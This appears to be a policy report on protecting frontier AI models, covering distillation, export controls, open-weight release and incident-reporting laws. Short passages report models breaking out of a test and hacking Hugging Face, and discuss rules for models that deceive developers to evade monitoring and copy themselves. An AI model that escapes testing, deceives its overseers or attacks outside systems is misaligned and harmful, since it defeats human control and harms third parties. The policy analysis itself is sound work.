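Early research suggested that distillation mostly copied style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The resulting models impressed human raters at first, but they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well.

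Student models improved once teacher models wrote out their reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples from its own R1 model to fine-tune a Qwen model roughly a twentieth of R1's size. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning, it solved only 47%. The Qwen model was already capable before fine-tuning, though, and competition mathematics is a narrow test with answers that are easy to check.

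The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek look modest next to those 800,000 samples, while the 13 million attributed to MiniMax look ample. The comparison is rough because a single programming task can take dozens of exchanges. At 50 exchanges a task, 13 million exchanges would give 260,000 worked examples. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but its disclosures and the agencies' advisory do not measure how much. Distillation probably saves a competent laboratory a good deal of time on particular skills, but the laboratory still needs a strong base model and the chips to train it.

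### Contracts, ownership and fraud

A developer's first remedy is to enforce its terms of service, which commonly forbid customers to train competing models on its model's answers. The developer can close an account on suspicion alone. To win damages, it would have to prove that a particular company was bound by the terms, trained on the answers and caused a measurable loss. The company may have bought access through a reseller and never agreed to the terms. If it is in China, a court there might not enforce an American judgment.

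The developer also cannot easily claim to own the answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, and under current US law, machine-written text without enough human authorship has no copyright.

Trade-secret law generally lets people buy a product and study it to learn how it works, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. A developer could similarly argue that 13 million answers obtained through false accounts reveal a secret that no single answer does. The argument is stronger if the copier extracts reasoning that the developer hides from customers, as Anthropic says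 Moonshot tried to do. No court has yet settled whether the argument is valid for AI models.

Fraud may be easier to prove. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove an intention to cause financial loss, so a distiller who paid full price under a false name could be guilty even if the developer lost nothing. Prosecutors would still have to show that the lie mattered to the sale and that access to the model counts as property. The stolen credit cards and access keys that Anthropic alleged in September would make a simpler case.

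Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases of identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud in which someone uses AI to break into computers. It does not mention distillation, and a customer who only asks a model questions is not using it to break into computers. The bipartisan bill on NIST guidance about distillation would not make distillation illegal either.

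### Checking customers and sharing warnings

Developers can also try to keep distillers out. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes fraudulent customers used most. Distillers are hard to spot from a single account's usage, because 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average only about 670 each, which a busy programmer might exceed in a month. Anthropic therefore looks for many accounts that send similar requests, follow the same timing or share a payment method.

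Even a good detector of distillers will flag many innocent people. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 21,600 distillers and about 99,800 ordinary customers, so 82% of the flagged accounts will be innocent. If the developer closes them all, it cuts off students and small businesses. If it asks for passports instead, it collects sensitive documents that hackers may steal, and it shuts out people who lack papers or have good reason to stay anonymous. Determined distillers can evade the check by paying real people to open accounts. It seems sensible to reserve identity checks for customers who buy very large volumes, and to slow suspicious accounts before closing them.

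Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. The White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Warnings don't need proof that would satisfy a court, so they can spread within hours, and a mistaken one could quickly leave an innocent start-up without access to any leading model. Competitors that agree to refuse a customer may also face claims under competition law.

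### Sanctions on companies

Where courts can't reach a foreign company, the US government can restrict its business with Americans. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, requires the President to sanction foreign persons who knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets. One ground for sanctions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023), is that the theft is reasonably likely to cause a significant threat to US national security or economic health. The President makes these findings without a trial.

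The government first used the Act in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). On October 19 it sanctioned Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. Such sanctions could hurt an investment firm that wants American money, but they would have little effect on a state-funded laboratory. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News'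 *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

To use the same Act against distillation, the government would have to treat a model's answers, or what they reveal about the model, as stolen trade secrets. It could do so without a court's agreement, which makes sanctions faster than a prosecution but mistakes harder to correct.

### Whether distillation should be unlawful

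Distillation is also a routine technique. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges, and academics use distillation to study how models learn. A ban on training with another model's outputs would prohibit much of this work. It would also be hard to obey, since so much text on the web now comes from AI.

Critics add that American developers are in a weak position to complain. They trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without asking, and defend this as fair use. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. It is hard to see why a model may learn from a novelist's writing without permission but not from Claude's output. Contract terms that forbid competing models also let a few large companies decide who may compete with them.

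These objections are convincing against a ban on distillation, but they don't justify using false names or stolen cards, or evading a developer's regional restrictions. A law against that conduct would not stop a company from distilling a model it can lawfully use, including any open-weight model whose licence allows it. Prosecutors could prove the offence from payment and account records, without having to establish what a foreign laboratory did with the answers.

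## Export licences for model weights and the exception for open release

Trade-secret law applies when someone takes a model against its developer's wishes. Export law also restricts transfers the developer chooses to make, such as copying its weights to a data centre abroad or letting a foreign colleague open the file. Export controls do little to prevent theft, because thieves don't apply for licences, but they let prosecutors add a criminal charge against anyone who is caught. They mainly affect where a developer keeps its weights and who works on them. In June 2026 the US government also used them to decide who could use a model.

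### How an export licence works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US controls on items with both civilian and military uses. An exporter first looks up its item on a control list. It then checks the destination, because an item that can go freely to Canada may need a licence for China. It also checks the recipient and the intended use, since exports to some recipients, such as certain foreign military intelligence services, need a licence even if the item isn't on the list. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter asks BIS for one, and BIS may approve the request, refuse it or attach conditions. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

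Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US counts as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. If exporting a model's weights to India required a licence, a developer in San Francisco would need one before giving an Indian engineer on a work visa access to them.

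Export law generally does not control published software and technology, an exclusion that is older than modern AI. A company might therefore need a licence to send model weights to one foreign customer but not to post them online for everyone.

BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a rule. It can also privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

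### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The first US control on model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (January 2025) states that exporters would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations to any of a broad set of countries. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

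Under a large exception, companies headquartered in the US or certain allied countries could send their weights anywhere without a licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS also planned security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad.

The rule exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the second exemption compared models by training compute, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger models. Controlling a closed model achieves little if rivals can already download an equally capable one, but training compute is a poor measure of capability. If a company published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 would be exempt, even if better training methods had made it far more capable. A Chinese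 developer could have freed many American models from control by publishing one very large model.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Its requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. BIS told its officials not to enforce it, but GAO, Congress's auditor, noted that the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS has since formally repealed the rule, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). As of December 2026, no licence requirement written specifically for model weights appears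 to be in force.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Amazon researchers then found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

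On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export either model or release it to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching off both models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

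Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he cited. One allows BIS to require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power.

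The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, had matched everything in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so the government could check. Anthropic also says that Commerce's own AI testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards, old and new, were extremely strong.

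The order also burdened people who had nothing to do with the bypass. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that the order could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Business customers had to find every place where their systems used the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company might break the rules indirectly, for example if a programming tool automatically sent a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

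On June 26 Lutnick partly reversed the order. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic no longer needed a licence to use it. Fable 5 stayed under export control until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

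*Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, another Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, gives Lutnick's list of what Anthropic had agreed to in return. The company would look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases, including for future models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. The company promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research.

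### Whether using a model counts as an export

A customer who uses Fable over the internet never receives its weights, so the letter depended on a claim that BIS had not made before: that giving someone access to a model is an export. There are three ways to argue that Commerce had power over the models, and they would support very different controls.

| What the developer exports | Legal basis | Whom a control would affect |
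|---|---|---|
| The weights | Fairly strong, since they are the technology itself | Staff and partners who can reach the file |
| Particular answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Arguable, if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who ask for such help |
| Any use of the model | Weak under BIS's past interpretations | Every foreign user |

Commerce appears to have relied on the broadest theory. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as a service outside export controls. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked the power. That November, BIS acted against remote use of chips by requiring licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese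 companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That rule controls hardware, so it doesn't depend on remote use being an export.

Commerce's best argument is probably that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a technique called distillation, without holding the weights. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule covers only source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers shouldn't count as a release of the model just because someone could slowly copy part of its ability from them.

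The powers chosen also suited the order badly. The military-intelligence provision covers a defined group of countries, but Lutnick's requirement applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little reason to decide the case.

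### Speed, reasons and due process

The government stopped Fable, a leading AI model, within hours, but reversing the order took 18 days. If foreign spies really had been using Fable to break into power stations, stopping it that quickly would have been very valuable, and few other legal tools could have worked as fast.

Anthropic says that the letter contained no details of the government's concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) what evidence Commerce had, whether it had told Anthropic and given it time to respond, and whether it had tested other companies' models by the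 same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. A company needs this information to plan a release or repair a model.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed public account of a bypass would help people repeat it. But officials could have given Anthropic the evidence in confidence and published the standard they were applying, and an independent official could have reviewed the order within a few days. These steps need not have delayed the shutdown. Courts are a weak substitute for these safeguards because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a government agency, so anyone who sues must generally argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

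Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, but the order didn't forbid Anthropic to serve American criminals. It worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A developer that checked every customer's passport could have kept serving Americans and using the model internally with American staff. The order therefore gives developers a reason to collect identity documents but gives the government little control over domestic misuse.

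The order changed other companies' behaviour too. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners on the day Commerce eased the restrictions. It did so at the administration's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the President had set up a supposedly voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models, but companies may find it hard to refuse a request when they have just seen what the government can do to a competitor.

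Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set the standards. The argument for a statute is strong even if Commerce was right about Fable, because the next administration could use a similar letter against a company it merely disliked. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, so even a justified order was bound to look like retaliation to some people.

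### What guarding closed weights achieves

Export controls and security measures protect closed weights, but the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months. If the gap is six months, a thief who copies a model on its release day can use it for six months before anyone can download something comparable, and one who copies it four months later gains two months. If a cap on outgoing data makes the copying take 200 days, even a thief who starts on release day gains nothing. Thieves gain the most from unreleased models. If a developer uses a model internally for five months before release, stealing it at the start of that period could give the thief 11 months.

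Defenders can use the delay to fix flaws before attackers get an equally good tool for finding them. For example, if a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders with access to it fixed half of the remaining flaws every two months, 125 would be left after six months. Attackers who got an open model of the same ability at that point would find those 125. If the weights leaked after two months, attackers would find 500.

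This works only if defenders have the model. For this reason, Anthropic began giving an earlier Mythos model to selected companies and institutions in April 2026, and about 200 firms had access by June. To keep the model from foreigners, the June order also took it away from defenders, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order.

A six-month delay is long enough to put some defences in place. Where defences take longer, it mostly postpones the harm. A phone company can update millions of phones in a week, while a hospital may run the same vulnerable scanner for ten years. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, six months might be enough to tighten the checks on companies that make DNA to order, but probably not to develop and mass-produce a vaccine.

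Guarding weights also preserves a lead over rivals, although the lead shrinks even without theft because training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a rival that waits six months can match today's model with roughly 40% of the compute. A rival that steals each new model avoids most of that delay. This could matter a great deal if the best models speed up AI research, because whoever has them can use them to build the next generation. The most advanced internal model is therefore probably the one most worth guarding, and open release by other companies does little to reduce its value.

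### The case for restricting open release

The Fable episode illustrates how a developer that publishes weights loses the ability to withdraw a model or add safeguards to it. Anthropic could switch its model off in hours, add a filter and switch it on again. If it had published the weights, the old version would have stayed on people's computers indefinitely. Anyone with a copy could have run it without the filters and cheaply trained away its refusals.

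Because publication is permanent, waiting can be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a model would enable $100 billion of harm, and that three more months of testing would have a 50% chance of discovering this. The testing prevents an expected $1 billion of harm (0.02 × 0.5 × $100 billion), so the delay is justified if three months without the open model costs society less than that. Supporters of restrictions therefore don't need to prove that a disaster is likely, but they do need to show that the testing has a fair chance of finding the problem.

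Much AI policy also relies on companies being able to watch their users. Reddie argues that regulators are moving from controlling weights and hardware towards controlling who uses a model and for what, because most of the important risks come from use. The developer of an open-weight model can't see who is running it or cut off a criminal's access, so a regulator has nobody to supervise.

### The case against restrictions

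Open models help many people who pose no danger. Researchers can study how they work internally, small companies can adapt them cheaply, and hospitals can use them without sending patients' records to another company. Open models also make it harder for a few firms to control the technology. The June order strengthened the argument for open models, because it could not have shut off a model that customers were already running on their own machines. After those 18 days, foreign businesses have a good reason to choose open weights, even if they perform somewhat worse.

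Restrictions may also achieve little. Gupta and Reddie's 2026 paper on compute controls pointed to military uses of small models on modest hardware, which a rule for frontier releases wouldn't affect. Restrictions also face a constitutional objection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts haven't settled whether it also protects weights, which people can't read as a message, but a ban on publishing them would face a legal challenge.

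In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency, weighed these arguments in a report that President Biden had requested. It considered marginal risk, which is how much danger an open-weight model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if the danger grew. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open release.

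NTIA's conclusion was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is weak evidence about those of late 2026. Its method, which considers how much danger an open release adds, has held up better. According to Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's model could already do what the Fable bypass allowed, so an open model with only that ability would have added almost no danger. Publishing the weights of Mythos 5 without safeguards in June would have added a great deal, because Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

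This suggests a narrow restriction, under which a developer would have to test a model before publishing its weights, both as built and after the kind of changes a malicious user could make. OpenAI did something like this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models, when it fine-tuned a copy to be more dangerous in biology and hacking and measured the result. If the altered model was no more dangerous than others already available, the developer could publish the weights at once. If it was much more dangerous, the developer would have to wait until defenders had caught up or comparable models were public. Developers could shorten the wait by keeping hazardous biology out of the training data.

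The EU AI Act already exempts most open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. It doesn't forbid publishing model weights, and neither do California's and New York's laws.

Foreign developers are the hardest problem for any such rule. If an American company had to hold back a model for six months and a Chinese company published an equally capable one after two, defenders would have gained only two months, and the American company's users would have switched to a model that US regulators had never tested. Two months might still be worth having for software flaws, which defenders can fix quickly, but a longer delay would require an agreement with the other countries whose companies publish leading models.

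## Registration, published safety plans and incident reports

A government can't respond to a theft or question a risky use of a model if it doesn't know about them. Officials get most of their information about frontier models from the developers, so several laws now require developers to disclose it. A developer may have to register, publish a safety framework, describe each model it releases, send officials regular summaries about internal deployment, and tell them quickly when something goes wrong.

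### The first federal duty

President Biden created the first such duty in the US with an executive order in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

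In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect these reports every quarter, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The order had required companies to report while they were still planning to train a model, which is earlier than most later laws require. Because it was an executive order, a new President could revoke it without Congress. Congress has not replaced it, and states have passed their own laws instead.

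### What developers file

Officials can use a register to see which companies a law covers and whom to contact. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to keep current filings on their ownership and business details, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 comparison of the state laws with a draft federal bill. New York had opened its register by November, The Paypers reported. California has no register, so its officials have to work out for themselves which companies SB 53 covers. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the compute threshold. Commission guidance tells providers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so they can give notice before they train the model.

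The FRONTIER Act would go further than the state registers. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing at the Commerce Department. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which could reveal a foreign investor. The House text sets a fine of $10,000 a day for not registering, or $3.65 million a year. A company that only just counts as large spends about $333 million a year on AI, so the fine would add about 1% to that, and a court order to comply would probably worry the company more.

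Large developers must also publish a safety framework. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, and how it uses outside assessors. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send their full framework to the Commission's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps assess or reduce the risks.

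The third filing is due when a developer releases a new model. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish the model's intended uses, its restrictions and a few basic facts, such as the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies already publish much of this in the "system cards" that accompany new models, and they can use those cards to comply. The bill is typical of those that have passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

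The rules differ most on incident reporting. The table compares them, using the Future of Privacy Forum's account for New York and Illinois.

| Law | Who files | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who reads it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
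| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Similar events that cause actual harm | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | Frontier developers | Similar events that cause actual harm | 72 hours | State authorities | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of systemic-risk models | Serious incidents, which under the Code include theft of weights | 2 to 15 days under the Code, with 5 for theft | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

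A company that hasn't signed the EU Code still has to report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act itself. But the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or damage to critical infrastructure, so a non-signatory could argue that a model theft doesn't count if it has caused no known harm.

Incident reports can contain little detail. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved, but the developer doesn't have to explain how a thief got in. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't tell how many companies have filed. The state is due to begin publishing anonymised yearly totals in 2027.

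### A theft, hour by hour

Suppose that in February 2028, when all the duties in the three state laws apply, someone steals the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer is large, sells the model in the US and Europe, and has signed the EU Code. The last column assumes that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act in its current form but left the state laws in place.

| Hour | What happens | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code | FRONTIER Act |
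|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alarm shows unusual traffic from a server | Nothing due | Nothing due | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 6 | Engineers confirm that someone has copied the weights | Nothing due | Nothing due | Five-day clock starts | 72-hour clock starts |
| 78 | The developer knows of no harm | Nothing due | Nothing due | Clock running | Report due |
| 126 | The developer still knows of no harm | Nothing due | Nothing due | First report due | Already reported |
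| 240 | Criminals use the copy to attack a hospital, a patient dies, and the developer learns of the link | 15-day clock starts | 72-hour clock starts | Developer updates its report | Developer can amend its report |
| 312 | Police investigate | Clock running | Report due | Already reported | Already reported |
| 600 | Police investigate | Report due | Already reported | Already reported | Already reported |

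If more patients were in imminent danger, California would require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, by hour 264.

For the first ten days, the state laws require nothing, because SB 53 counts a theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The states' reporting deadlines might never start to run. The stolen copy runs on someone else's machines and sends the developer no logs, so the developer may never connect it with a death. If a foreign government quietly used the copy to speed up its own AI research, nobody would be injured. A developer could therefore lawfully avoid telling any of the three states about the kind of theft that governments worry about most.

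SB 53 has a different rule for a model that copies itself. The developer would have to report the episode even if nobody was hurt, provided that the model deceived the developer to get around monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk in the process. So if nobody was hurt, a developer might have to report a model that escaped by deception but not a spy's theft of the same file. The difference is hard to justify, since the spy's copy could be just as dangerous.

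OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, would probably not have been reportable in California either, because it caused no known injury and happened during an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would make loss of control reportable even without harm, but it doesn't define "loss of control". A separate House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would also cover near misses, where serious harm was likely and only luck or someone else's action prevented it.

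Other laws may require a company to disclose a theft sooner. A company listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This rule applies to Google and Meta but not to private start-ups.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline, though politicians have argued a good deal about whether to allow 15 days or 72 hours. If a thief gains six months' use of a model before anyone can download an equivalent, reporting the theft on day 15 instead of day 3 uses up another 7% of that time. With no report at all, officials can't warn other developers about the flaw the thief used, or help hospitals and banks prepare. Speed matters most if the copying is still going on, because investigators might be able to stop it.

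A broad definition can also produce too many reports. The FRONTIER Act covers any "unauthorized access" to weights, which could include an engineer opening the wrong folder. If a company sends hundreds of such reports, officials may miss a report of espionage. Aviation handles large numbers of minor reports by collecting them confidentially and generally not punishing pilots who promptly report an honest mistake. A separate agency with subpoena power investigates crashes. The FRONTIER Act would create an office to receive reports, but it offers no leniency for prompt reporting and gives the office no power to subpoena records after an incident.

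### Models that stay inside the company

Most reporting duties begin at release, so officials may learn little about a model that its developer has already used internally for months. This makes internal deployment the largest gap in the oversight of known developers. Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

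SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models. A large developer's framework must address the catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer must review its safeguards as part of deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The law doesn't define "extensively". The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public, but lawmakers removed that provision, according to a California Legislature analysis.

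Suppose a developer begins using a new model on January 2 to write and run training code, and sends its summary at the end of March. No official knows about the model for three months, and by then the developer may have used it to train the next one. The developer may state in the summary that the risk is low, but SB 53 gives the office no right to see the full assessment and no power to stop the work.

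The FRONTIER Act has almost the same three-month rule, except that the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule. This is a useful improvement, because a developer in California could argue that one summary a year is reasonable. The bill also requires the framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. Both rules cover only large developers, so a rich laboratory with no revenue would be exempt.

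A recital to the EU's AI Act (an explanatory passage without binding force) exempts models used only for internal processes, except systemic-risk models, which should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission may therefore learn early, through the two-week notice, that such a model exists, but the detailed report on its risks is due only when the company puts the model on the market.

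A better rule would require notice before risky internal use begins. Developers reasonably object to reporting every experiment, so the requirement could depend on what the company lets the model do. For example, a developer might have to notify officials before letting a model start training runs or change security settings without human approval. It would then report a few decisions a year, and its researchers could keep testing models in isolated environments without paperwork.

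### Employees who know what happened

All these duties depend on developers reporting honestly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers are probably the most useful of these for internal models, because journalists and prosecutors also depend on insiders for information.

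Employees have had good reason to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, and bans retaliation against those who make them. To be protected, employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

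SB 53's whistleblower protection partly makes up for the law's narrow definition of an incident. A security engineer who thinks the theft of a dangerous model puts the public at risk can tell the attorney general, even if the company has no duty to report the theft. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who discovers the problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 doesn't protect leaks to the press, and lawmakers removed contractors from its protections before passing it. Contractors run parts of many companies' networks and data centres, so they may be among the first to notice a theft.

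Illinois has similar protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York has a general law that protects employees and many independent contractors who disclose a substantial danger to public safety.

A small increase in people's willingness to speak can make a concealed theft much more likely to be reported. If 30 people know about the theft and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 26% (1 − 0.99^30). If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of a report rises to 79%. This assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues influence each other, so the real figures would differ. Compartmentalising information to stop spies also reduces the number of people who could report a theft. If only five people know, the chance of a report at 5% each falls to 23%, which makes protecting those few more important.

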